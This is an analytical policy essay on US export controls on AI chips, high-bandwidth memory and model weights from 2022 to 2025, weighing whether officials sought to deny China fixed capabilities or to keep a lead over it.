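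A shortage of memory can limit production even if a company has plenty of processors. Suppose a company can make a million processors a year and each finished chip needs six stacks of memory. If it can get only three million stacks a year, it can finish only 500,000 chips, and doubling its processor production would add nothing. A memory control can therefore limit output even where equipment controls have failed, though a stockpile can delay the effect and a new supplier can end it. CSIS says large-scale Chinese stockpiling of HBM had begun by early August 2024, four months before the rule. In the example, a stockpile of six million stacks would cover the company's shortfall for two years.

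BIS applied the new control only to memory shipped separately. If the memory was already built into a processor, the existing limits on the finished chip applied instead. Chinese data centers could therefore still legally get advanced memory inside imported processors, even though Chinese chip designers had lost their legal supply. According to CSIS, Nvidia could still sell China its H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule, with newer memory than Huawei could legally buy for its own AI chips.

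An official concerned only with the total computing power in China would have reason to worry about both. The difference makes more sense if the aim was to stop China from replacing American chips, because Washington could cut off the H20 later. BIS explained the difference more simply, saying its limits on finished chips already dealt with the danger.

BIS also described the harms the memory control was meant to prevent. It wrote that the AI and supercomputing applications that need HBM could serve advanced military and intelligence purposes, "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and help governments conduct mass surveillance.

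The reference to non-experts is the largest change from 2022, when BIS was worried about government scientists using supercomputers to improve nuclear weapons and missiles. China already has a nuclear arsenal and the specialists to maintain it, so its government does not need an AI model for basic instruction. The new concern is that people without that training, such as members of a terrorist group, might follow a model's instructions. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS extended this concern to cyberweapons and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

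Misuse by non-experts fits a fixed-capability goal better than almost anything in the earlier preambles, since the harm does not depend on the size of the American lead. But it is an awkward argument for restricting chip production in China in particular, because an American model with the same ability would be just as dangerous. BIS did not explain how a non-expert would get a Chinese model, why Chinese developers were more likely than others to release one, or how to tell when a model had reached the dangerous level. A month later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS treated such misuse as a worldwide concern.

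The other harms are closer to those listed in 2022, which included surveillance. BIS again referred to the use of AI to monitor minorities and political dissidents.

### Companies that could build the industry

The companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 entities. BIS said it listed 110 of them because they helped to develop or produce chips for military use. CSIS notes that most of the additions were equipment makers and their subsidiaries, so BIS was mainly listing companies that might replace foreign suppliers.

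BIS cited self-sufficiency directly as a reason for listing some of the others. It listed ten companies because they might help Huawei support the government's goal of "indigenous production" of advanced chips. It listed three more, including the investment firms JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, for helping China's government try to buy foreign chip manufacturers and move them to China. Investment firms have little use for chipmaking equipment, so listing them suggests that BIS wanted to hold back China's chip industry as a whole, and not just to keep particular goods out of particular weapons.

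BIS did not try to hold back the whole Chinese chip industry, however. It tightened its licensing policy on SMIC to a presumption of denial, but agreed to consider applications case by case for plants using 200-millimeter wafers, an older size of silicon disc. Under a new exception, it allowed the memory maker Wuhan Xinxin to receive less advanced equipment as long as the company did not use it for advanced chips. BIS explained in the main rule that some machines useful for advanced chips also had legitimate uses in making older ones, and so did not justify a China-wide license requirement.

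CSIS criticizes these concessions. Wuhan Xinxin was reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM, and could buy equipment for older chips and switch it to HBM later. BIS also left out CXMT, China's strongest producer of ordinary computer memory and a likely future maker of HBM. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued against including it. Commercial and diplomatic pressure may explain some of the gaps, so they are weak evidence of how much Chinese production BIS was willing to accept.

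### A goal in itself or a means to one

If the aim was to prevent any advanced chip production in China, it had already failed. CSIS recalls that Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had claimed the earlier controls would shut down advanced production at SMIC and other Chinese plants, but they did not. BIS's December press release described measures to "further impair" China's capability, which implies that some capability existed. The rule's preamble is inconsistent. In its discussion of memory, BIS said it wanted to "slow" China's attempts to make advanced AI chips, but a few paragraphs later it said it wanted to "prevent" China from producing such chips with HBM.

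Some details of the rule fit the aim of slowing production better. The law firm Covington notes that BIS began controlling technology that raises the hourly output of certain lithography machines by more than 1 percent. This limit is useful mainly against plants that already make advanced chips, because it restricts how many they can produce. The earlier controls had also worked best at limiting quantity. According to CSIS, SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers a month but was still in the low tens of thousands.

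Slowing China's production does not necessarily imply a relative goal, though, since it serves either kind of goal. Industry tends to describe the result as a lag. Bits&Chips reports that Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, put China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind the West because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. BIS set no target for the size of the lag. It changed its definition of advanced memory in December to close a possible workaround, not because American memory had improved. This counts against the view that BIS was seeking a bounded lead.

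The press release lists two "primary objectives": slowing China's development of AI that could change warfare, and impairing its development of an independent chip industry. Listing them together makes the second look like a goal in itself. In the same release, Estevez said the United States had to "stay ahead" of China by protecting its technology. The preamble also refers to a "related detriment" to the technology leadership of the United States and its allies. These phrases support the idea that the goal was to keep a lead over China more directly than anything BIS wrote about the purpose of the 2022 and 2023 rules.

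Even so, self-sufficiency is better understood as a threat to the controls than as the ultimate harm. BIS usually explained its objection to a Chinese chip industry by citing weapons, surveillance or military AI, and it let China keep buying equipment for older chips. An official who opposed self-sufficiency for its own sake would have had less reason to make that exception. Preserving the controls is useful whether officials want to keep China below a fixed level or behind the United States, so we can't tell from the self-sufficiency argument which BIS wanted.

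The controls may also encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. Radio Free Asia's *US targets China's chip industry with new export controls* (2024) attributes China's recent push for self-sufficiency to the restrictions. BIS traced the ambition back decades, but it also described China's new plants and its funding for domestic equipment makers as a response to the controls. If so, officials gain time now but lose influence later. That trade-off is much more attractive to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive than to someone concerned with the military balance in 2049.

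Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did not expect the rule to stop China for good. Three weeks after the rule's release, she called attempts to hold China back "a fool's errand" in a Wall Street Journal interview (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). According to Asia Times, she described the export controls as "speed bumps".

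## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: controlling where frontier models are trained

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its first three rules to limit what China and certain other countries could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended its controls to the rest of the world. According to the rule's preamble, BIS had based the earlier controls on a finding that military and intelligence services in some countries could do harm with even a small number of advanced chips. BIS was now concerned about large numbers of chips in other countries, enough to train one of the most advanced models, because the chips or the finished model might then reach China or a terrorist group.

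BIS also described the aim of its 2022 rule as stopping "certain foreign military and intelligence services" from developing their own advanced AI and weapons modeling. That description is narrower than the rule, which covered every buyer in China, and it fits a goal of denying a fixed level of capability. But BIS also wrote that the risk of theft might be most acute at the "constantly advancing frontier" of AI, so what it wanted to protect in 2025 would change as AI advanced.

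### Risks, benefits and the use of delay

BIS repeated the risks it had cited a month earlier for its controls on high-bandwidth memory: military and intelligence uses, non-experts developing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It attributed these risks to the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2024. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security report of April 2024, which found that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for governments and other groups. BIS gave its own example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give a non-expert laboratory protocols and then help when something went wrong. Both documents describe what models might make possible, and BIS cited no case of someone using a model this way.

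In the January rule, BIS said a non-expert could get hold of a dangerous model if its weights were stolen. It had not explained in December how this would happen. Developers usually build in safeguards so that a chatbot will refuse to help with a weapon, but someone who has the weights can remove them more easily. A stolen file is also easy to copy, so a terrorist group that obtained one could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

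The rule gave almost as much space to the benefits of advanced models. BIS expected them to speed up drug development, improve climate modeling and provide personal tutors, and argued that the world would not get the full benefit unless trusted foreign companies could obtain large quantities of chips. BIS also cited American leadership as a reason to allow chip exports, since US developers might need to build large clusters and store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

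In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS said that spreading AI in stages would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models more fully and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread globally. In earlier preambles, it had not said what the United States would do with any time it gained. Such a delay can be useful even if every country eventually gets the same models, provided that someone does the safety work in the meantime. BIS did not say who would do that work or what would happen if it was not finished in time.

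### Who could buy chips, and how many

The worldwide license requirement covered even close allies, but BIS softened it with exceptions and quotas. BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Most commentators convert TPP into an equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia chips that were then standard for AI work.

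| Buyer | Chips available | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies based and located in the 18 partner countries | No fixed limit and generally no license, after certifying that they will follow the rules | Keep large clusters where the risk of diversion is low |
| Small buyers in most other countries | 26.9 million TPP a year each, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license | Leave ordinary business alone |
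| Larger buyers in those countries | Licenses up to a shared national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 | Limit diversion and encourage buyers to accept security conditions |
| Companies that pass a US government review | Much larger amounts, under security conditions | Allow big data centers outside the partner countries |
| Buyers in or from arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Deny advanced chips to countries of concern |

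BIS kept its strict treatment of the arms-embargoed group, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A further exception let private companies outside that group receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage, to avoid disrupting the supply chain.

BIS chose the 18 partners by two tests. The government had to have taken measures against diversion, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to advance the shared interests of the United States and its allies. Only the first test concerns chip security. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis (Harithas, 2025), reports that the list left out Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. Harithas suspects that Washington wanted partners that were not only loyal but also matched its own enforcement of export controls.

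As in the 2023 rule, a company's nationality mattered as well as its location. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, which is based in Sweden, a partner country, but would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

Harithas converts the national cap of 790 million TPP into 49,901 H100s, which implies about 15,830 TPP per chip. The White House used the round figure of 50,000 advanced chips, as did the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips could double its cap to about 100,000.

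The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have to wait. Harithas calls it a shrinking allowance, because the same TPP covers only 21,987 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,192 GB300s. The number of chips shrinks, but their combined computing power stays the same. The country's computing power falls only relative to that of the leading developers, whose clusters keep growing.

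The national allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, comes to about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a developer put all of it into one cluster and achieved 40 percent of that speed, a rate assumed here for a well-run training job, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 59 days. BIS chose 10^26 as the threshold for its control on model weights. It said the cap would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier", but the cap alone would not have stopped a country from training a model above that threshold. The country would, however, have had to give one developer every chip, leaving none for its hospitals, banks and ministries.

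### Trusted companies and a one-year lag

BIS offered much larger quantities to "validated end users", companies that had passed a government review and accepted continuing conditions. A company based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would therefore have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 outside the partner group, spread over at least four countries.

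Other companies, such as an Indian or Emirati data center operator, could apply for approval country by country. BIS gave each company an allocation for each approved country, which was separate from the national cap and rose over time.

| Period | TPP per company per country | H100s | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 |
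| Last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 11 |
| All of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 |

The last two columns use the same conversion and the same assumptions as the example of the national cap.

BIS said it set the increases after studying how large a cluster developers needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It kept the allocations "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind, intending to let these companies have more computing power as the leaders advanced without catching up. BIS had not specified the length of the lead in any of the earlier preambles.

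The schedule does not follow the principle perfectly. The allocation grows 2.7-fold during 2026 but by less than a fifth in 2027, although BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing the scale of their models several-fold each year. At that pace, the lag would have grown to well over a year by late 2027. BIS may have been cautious about setting allocations so far ahead. It planned to review them annually and set none beyond 2027.

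The companies meant to stay a year behind were those covered by the allocations, in countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. China had no allocation, and BIS did not say how large a lead over China would be enough. A limited lead over friendly or neutral countries is compatible with either a fixed-capability goal for China or a maximal lead over it.

The security conditions were meant to stop chips and weights from leaving the data center. Companies had to meet requirements based on the strictest level of the US government's program for vetting its cloud suppliers. Server rooms could have no windows. Applicants from outside the partner countries had to explain how they could prove that the chips had not moved, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

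To protect model weights, companies had to limit how fast data could flow out through each connection to the model. If the limit was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface built for tasks such as answering queries. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold was about 63 kilobytes a second.

One condition, which had less to do with theft, required companies to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from China and other embargoed countries. Chinese networking equipment in a data center could plausibly help a spy. The security case for removing Chinese AI chips is weaker, since a Huawei processor in one building does not make it much easier to smuggle an H100 out of another. But the condition would have taken customers from Huawei, which fits the effort in the December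 rule to hold back China's chip industry.

The restriction on training was the most revealing, because it showed that BIS trusted validated companies with the hardware but wanted training to happen in the United States or partner countries. A validated company needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by the new weight control anywhere else. It could run such a model there for customers, and could fine-tune one (adjust a finished model for a particular use) if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. By 2027 an approved operator in India could have had enough chips to perform 10^26 operations in nine days and still have needed permission to train a covered model with them.

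### A fixed threshold and a moving exemption

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including those trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. Companies based in the partner countries could receive the weights without a license in most places if their facilities were secure. Applicants from elsewhere faced a presumption of denial.

A technical note to the rule gives a way to count the operations. Training a simple model takes about six operations per weight for each item of training data. A model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text on which language models train. To counter evasion, BIS required developers to count the operations used to generate training data if more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data generated by another AI model.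 If that other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

BIS used compute as its measure because more of it generally produces a more capable model when the design stays the same. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures. BIS gave two reasons for choosing a threshold of 10^26 operations. First, models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not work. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to threatening activities.

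The second reason comes closer than anything else in the four rules to naming a danger level, because it links an amount of training compute to an increase in risk that does not depend on how good American models are. But BIS admitted that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities". It left them out because it could no longer contain them, so the threshold covered only models that were both dangerous and still possible to control in January 2025.

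At that time 10^26 was close to the frontier. Harithas puts it ten times above the level of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024. Even BIS's planning figures implied that it would not stay there. If the company allocations were about a year behind, BIS must have expected a leading developer to need about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 320,000 during 2026. On the assumptions used above, a three-month run would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations on the smaller cluster and about 10^27 on the larger one. So 10^26 was at most the lower edge of the frontier in 2025, and leading developers had almost certainly far exceeded it by 2026.

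Harithas describes the rule as keeping most countries a generation behind a frontier that the rule defines as 10^26 operations. This description merges two benchmarks, because BIS set the company allocations a year behind a growing cluster but kept the 10^26 threshold constant.

The rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for closed models, but it exempted any model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best open model. The effective threshold was therefore the larger of these two numbers. If a company published an open model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then no longer need a license, although BIS had considered that level dangerous in January 2025.

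BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. That is sensible, but it means that any developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model. The exemption reflects what BIS thought it could still prevent, not necessarily a belief that the newly exempt models were safe.

The threshold could not fall, because 10^26 was fixed and BIS specified that O should not fall as training methods improved, to give companies certainty. A fixed limit on capability needs a compute limit that falls as training becomes more efficient, so this control would have weakened over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, also models how more actors gain a reason to acquire a capability as the cost of reproducing it drops.

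BIS did not control open weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Small companies and independent researchers also used open models, including for work on safety and defenses against cyberattacks. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep monitoring them. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the result closed without the controls applying, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

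### Objections to the design

Harithas objects mainly to how the rule treats the middle group of countries. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also built their AI plans around access to more chips. The rule now set how far behind they had to stay. Some would try to join the partner group, and some might turn to China. Harithas thinks people overlook a third possibility, that several of them would cooperate on middling AI systems that did not depend on the United States.

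A common reply is that the limits would have little practical effect. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Harithas, more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and partner countries. Few of the other countries had been serious contenders to train leading models. Harithas answers that people resent being forbidden to do something even when they were unlikely to do it. He has a point about the politics, but the reply is stronger on the economics. The White House argued that the cap left enough chips for foreign governments, health care providers and other local businesses, and a country that wanted AI mainly for those uses could probably have managed with 50,000 H100s for a year or two.

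Defenders could also point out that BIS placed no new restrictions on apps and programming interfaces, so everyone kept access to the most advanced models through them. A hospital in Jakarta could use the best American model without owning a chip. This answers the complaint about lost benefits but strengthens the complaint about dependence, since the hospital would rely on an American company and on the American government's continued goodwill.

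Harithas also expects the rule to push countries toward open models. American export law covered closed weights trained on US-controlled hardware but not open weights, so a developer could escape the control by publishing. He notes that China contributes the most open models and might therefore lead an alternative to American AI. The incentive to publish would have affected few developers at first, because hardly anyone outside the United States and its partners was training models with 10^26 operations. Countries choosing which model to build on had a much more immediate reason to prefer open weights, because no foreign government could withhold them.

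To get the rule's broadest approval, a company had to meet 19 sets of requirements, by Harithas's count, from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. Cloud companies prefer to build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and the rule would sometimes have forced them to build elsewhere. Large American and allied firms had an advantage because they already had much of the necessary security and paperwork, and one approval covered most of the world. A smaller operator in Malaysia would have had to apply separately for each country, and perhaps replace its Chinese networking equipment first.

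The public had until 15 May 2025 to comment, and the rule's Federal Register record (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)) lists 67 comments as of that month. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS had by then announced it would rescind the rule, so BIS did not publish the detailed replies to comments that make the 2023 rule informative.

Whether the rule was worth its drawbacks depends largely on how soon one expects AI to become extremely powerful. Harithas concedes that annoying the middle group might be acceptable if human-level general AI were only two or three years away. If the contest lasts for decades, those countries' cooperation matters more, and a rule that encourages them to find other suppliers could undermine its own aims. BIS set its allocations for three years, which fits the shorter timeline, though it may just have been unwilling to forecast further ahead.

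### Which aim explains the design

Officials described the purpose differently on the day of the release. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would help keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries. Matthew Borman, the acting assistant secretary for export administration, talked about weapons systems and other military uses.

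Sullivan's sentence about infrastructure is the best guide to the rule. BIS let approved companies own hundreds of thousands of chips in the middle group of countries, run frontier models on them and sell the results, but reserved training those models for the United States and its partners. Open access through programming interfaces would have made no sense if BIS had wanted to deny those countries what advanced AI can do. BIS also would not have let several companies in one country each hold up to 320,000 H100s outside the national cap if it had wanted simply to limit how many chips those countries had.

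BIS wanted to keep training in trusted places mainly to deny dangerous models to China and terrorists. It gave the risk of theft and diversion as the reason for most of the rule's conditions, and even close allies had to meet security standards. The weakness of this explanation is that the rule controlled model weights using a fixed threshold that would soon fall behind the field and an exemption that would expand as open models improved. BIS could hope to delay the spread of each generation of models, but the rule could not keep a given capability out of reach permanently, and BIS itself predicted in the preamble that increasingly powerful models would keep becoming available abroad.

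The aim of preserving American leadership explains some details of the rule that security does not. BIS let companies ship chips to countries such as Britain without a license, so the risk of theft is a poor reason for requiring an American company to keep half of its computing power in the United States rather than put more of it in Britain. The condition about Chinese AI chips also looks like an attempt to compete with Chinese suppliers. Both requirements would have helped preserve the lead that the United States already had. Sullivan's word "extend" suggests a maximal lead, but BIS set no target in the rule for the American lead over China. The only gap it specified, about 12 months, applied to countries it was willing to supply.

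## What officials said outside the rules: "as large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first chip rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a technology policy conference that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. BIS never stated that goal so plainly in a rule's preamble. Over the next two years, other senior officials used similar language in public, though several also talked about preventing China from gaining particular dangerous capabilities.

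### The end of the sliding scale

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips. He described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", in which the government tried to preserve "relative" advantages in certain key technologies and thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said the strategic environment no longer allowed this.

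A sliding scale lets the rival improve along with the leader. Suppose a new generation of chips appears every two years, each twice as fast as the last, and the rival imports all its chips. The leader has just reached generation 10 and exports generation 8.

| Years from the start | Leader's best chip | Rival's chip on a sliding scale | Rival's chip under a frozen limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generation 10 | Generation 8 (a quarter of the speed) | Generation 8 (a quarter) |
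| 4 | Generation 12 | Generation 10 (a quarter) | Generation 8 (one-sixteenth) |
| 6 | Generation 13 | Generation 11 (a quarter) | Generation 8 (one-thirty-second) |

Under the sliding scale, the leader's chips are always four times as fast as the rival's, but after four years the rival owns the chips that were the world's best at the start.

Sullivan was moving from the goal of a bounded lead to that of a maximal lead. Both goals are frontier-relative, since any lead is measured against a competitor, even though he used the word "relative" for the policy he was dropping. A fixed-capability goal would require naming something China must not be able to do, which Sullivan did not do.

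Sullivan's rejection of the sliding scale is weak evidence on its own that he wanted a maximal lead. An official who only wanted to keep the rival below a fixed danger level would also reject the sliding scale, because it lets the rival eventually pass any such level. The better evidence is that Sullivan proposed "as large of a lead as possible" instead.

He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" for other technologies, and said the United States faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it. He did not spell out his reasoning further. Presumably he thought that better chips speed up work in many other fields, so a small gap in chips can grow into large gaps elsewhere, and that a two-generation lead is a thin margin against a rival who might jump ahead.

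Sullivan also wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people", which is close to how BIS described harmful uses three weeks later. He praised the controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He argued that they showed export controls could harm an adversary and gradually weaken its forces. Weakening an army at war is a different aim from staying ahead of it, and Sullivan did not propose weakening China's.

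### Two officials repeat the policy

Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Sullivan's National Security Council staff, took questions in a public webcast at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said the government could no longer "just stay a couple generations ahead" and had to try to "extend absolute advantage". By "absolute" he almost certainly meant a maximal lead rather than a fixed level, since he did not object when the moderator paraphrased the policy as keeping as much of a lead as possible.

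Chhabra explained more clearly than Sullivan what makes a lead "possible". He said it made no sense to restrict something that China could copy overnight, or that a company in another country would sell instead. The government therefore looked for technologies that take years of engineering experience to reproduce, and his main example was chipmaking equipment. These conditions limit the lead to what controls can achieve. Someone worried about a rival reaching a dangerous level of capability would also want to know how much each technology helps it get there.

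The moderator also asked about Commerce Department letters restricting sales of Nvidia's leading server chips. Chhabra said a public rule usually follows such letters. He then said he was concerned that some countries might use the chips for purposes including large language models and weapons development. He spoke a week before the first rule and a year before BIS put AI models at the center of a preamble, so officials were evidently thinking about language models earlier than the preambles suggest.

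Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke to policy analysts and national reporters on 27 October 2022 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) records him saying, with reference to Sullivan, that the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". He probably meant that the goal had become more ambitious, although any lead at all would satisfy his words if taken literally. He said this while explaining how the rule's limits on components would slow China's efforts to build its own chipmaking tools, and he cited Sullivan's policy as his own.

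Paul Scharre of CNAS then asked whether the limit on chips would rise as technology advanced or stay fixed. Estevez called it a "floor" and said he expected to be standing on it. That answer rules out a bounded lead, at least as an intention, but fits a maximal lead and a fixed goal equally well.

Much of what Estevez said that day sounds more like a fixed goal. He described the controls as "purely about national security" and denied wanting to destroy China's economy. He was worried about chips for sensors, precision-guided weapons and AI used for repression, but did not object to Chinese plants making chips for airbags. An analyst from the Carnegie Endowment said the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that he could consider the economic effect, but national security would override it.

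Estevez was less consistent about what might end the controls. He said BIS would finish its review of China policy when China changed its behavior. When a reporter asked what that would take, he began a list: China would have to stop threatening its neighbors, using Western technology to violate human rights, stealing intellectual property and coercing companies. If the aim were the largest possible lead, better behavior would be no reason to relax the controls. But he immediately added that changing China's behavior was not his job, so the list is weak evidence of the conditions he would have accepted.

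Estevez also saw export controls as part of deterrence. He expected the United States to take additional measures if trouble began in the Taiwan Strait. That threat works only if the United States still has something to withhold, so it is in some tension with seeking the largest possible lead immediately.

### Both goals in one sentence

When BIS revised the controls on 17 October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the goal had not changed. Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) quotes her as saying it was to limit China's access to advanced chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". She said AI could do great harm in the hands of the wrong militaries, and that the controls were not designed to impair China's economic growth. Her remarks are mostly about denying China access, which supports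 a fixed goal, but "breakthroughs" does not specify a level of capability, since a breakthrough could be new to the world or only new to China.

Three weeks later Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who ran export administration at BIS, briefed the public on how the revised rules worked. The trade newsletter WTTL published her remarks, edited for brevity. She said experts inside and outside government had been studying which technologies the United States needed to restrict. One purpose was to keep China from obtaining the "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future AI models might have, and another was to "maintain a relative AI advantage over China for military and national security purposes".

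Kendler's "absolute" and "relative" match the two kinds of goal, unlike Chhabra's and Sullivan's. A fixed goal would deny China dangerous absolute capabilities, and her reference to future models implies that China did not yet have them. Seeking a relative advantage is a frontier-relative goal. She did not say how large the advantage should be, so it is unclear whether she wanted a bounded or a maximal lead. She also limited the advantage to military and security purposes, which is narrower than leading in AI generally.

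Of the officials' statements, Kendler's is probably the best evidence that the controls had both goals, because she helped run them and was explaining them to people who had to comply. Within weeks of the 2023 rule's release, she gave an American advantage in AI as one of its purposes. BIS had not done so in the rule's preamble, though it had written there about China's wish to surpass American military capabilities.

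She also insisted that "our policy intent has not changed at all" since 2022. If so, both goals lay behind the first rule too. But officials generally like to present a revised rule as continuous with the old one, so her remark is not reliable evidence of what BIS intended a year earlier. Kendler also did not say which goal would take priority if one were met and the other were not, as would happen if China trained a dangerous model while falling further behind.

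### Raimondo's warning to chip designers

On 2 December 2023 Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California to an audience that included lawmakers and the heads of chip companies. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reports that she put the United States "a couple of years ahead of China" and said it could not let China catch up. This is a frontier-relative goal, but she was describing the existing gap and did not say whether a smaller one would be enough. In the same speech she called supercomputing and AI chips in the wrong hands as deadly as any weapon, a claim that does not depend on which country is ahead.

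Raimondo was asking Congress for money. She said BIS had a budget of $200 million, about the price of a few fighter jets and no more than it had a decade earlier. Making that request to a defense audience gave her a strong reason to describe the threat in the starkest terms.

Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reports that Raimondo also singled out Nvidia, which had designed chips for the Chinese market after the first controls and three more after BIS tightened the controls. She warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" and the result enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day".

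On this view, the number in the rule only approximates what matters, which is what the chip allows China to do. This view counts against a bounded lead as the aim, because Raimondo did not ask how far the redesigned chip lagged behind Nvidia's best. It could reflect a fixed goal, but "do AI" is too vague to define a danger level, since an ordinary laptop can run some AI models. It could equally reflect the aim of a maximal lead, because every useful chip that reaches China narrows the gap.

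BIS did not follow through on Raimondo's warning. A year later, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which it had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. The warning is better evidence of how she wanted chip designers to behave than of which chips BIS would restrict.

She also gave a practical reason for controlling whole classes of technology across a country. When BIS restricted one Chinese company at a time, she said, China could clone new ones, which left officials playing "whack-a-mole". That reason would justify a countrywide control under any of the goals.

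### "Small yard, high fence" and the AI memorandum

The Biden administration often explained its technology controls with the phrase "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of technologies the government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) says officials used the metaphor repeatedly over the previous two years.

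Sullivan used the yard-and-fence metaphor in a speech on economic policy at the Brookings Institution on 23 October 2024. The speech was partly meant to reassure foreign partners about American trade. He said the fence was high for a narrow set of sensitive technologies, the yard was small, and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly" (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*). He thought it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded at all.

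The "small yard" metaphor describes the scope of the controls, though people sometimes take it as evidence of a modest goal. A government can want the largest possible lead in advanced chips and still trade freely in everything else. The size of the yard also depends on how one measures it. The restricted chips are a small share of all chips, as Raimondo pointed out in 2023, but developers in almost any industry may need them to train advanced AI.

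Sullivan's four questions for choosing controls are better evidence. He asked which technologies were or would become foundational to national security, where the United States had an advantage that competitors would try hardest to erase, whether those competitors had substitutes, and how large a coalition would support the control. The last two questions concern whether a control can work, much like Chhabra's conditions in 2022. The second favors controls in areas where the United States has a lead to protect. Sullivan did not ask at what level a rival's capability would become dangerous.

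Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Medill on the Hill that the questions suggested a more moderate and realistic tone than Sullivan's remarks two years earlier. The tone was milder, but Sullivan did not return to the sliding scale. He justified controls by the risk that other countries would "gain military advantage over the United States and our friends". That standard is also relative, but read strictly, it requires only that China not pull ahead militarily, which is a much weaker aim than the largest possible lead in chips.

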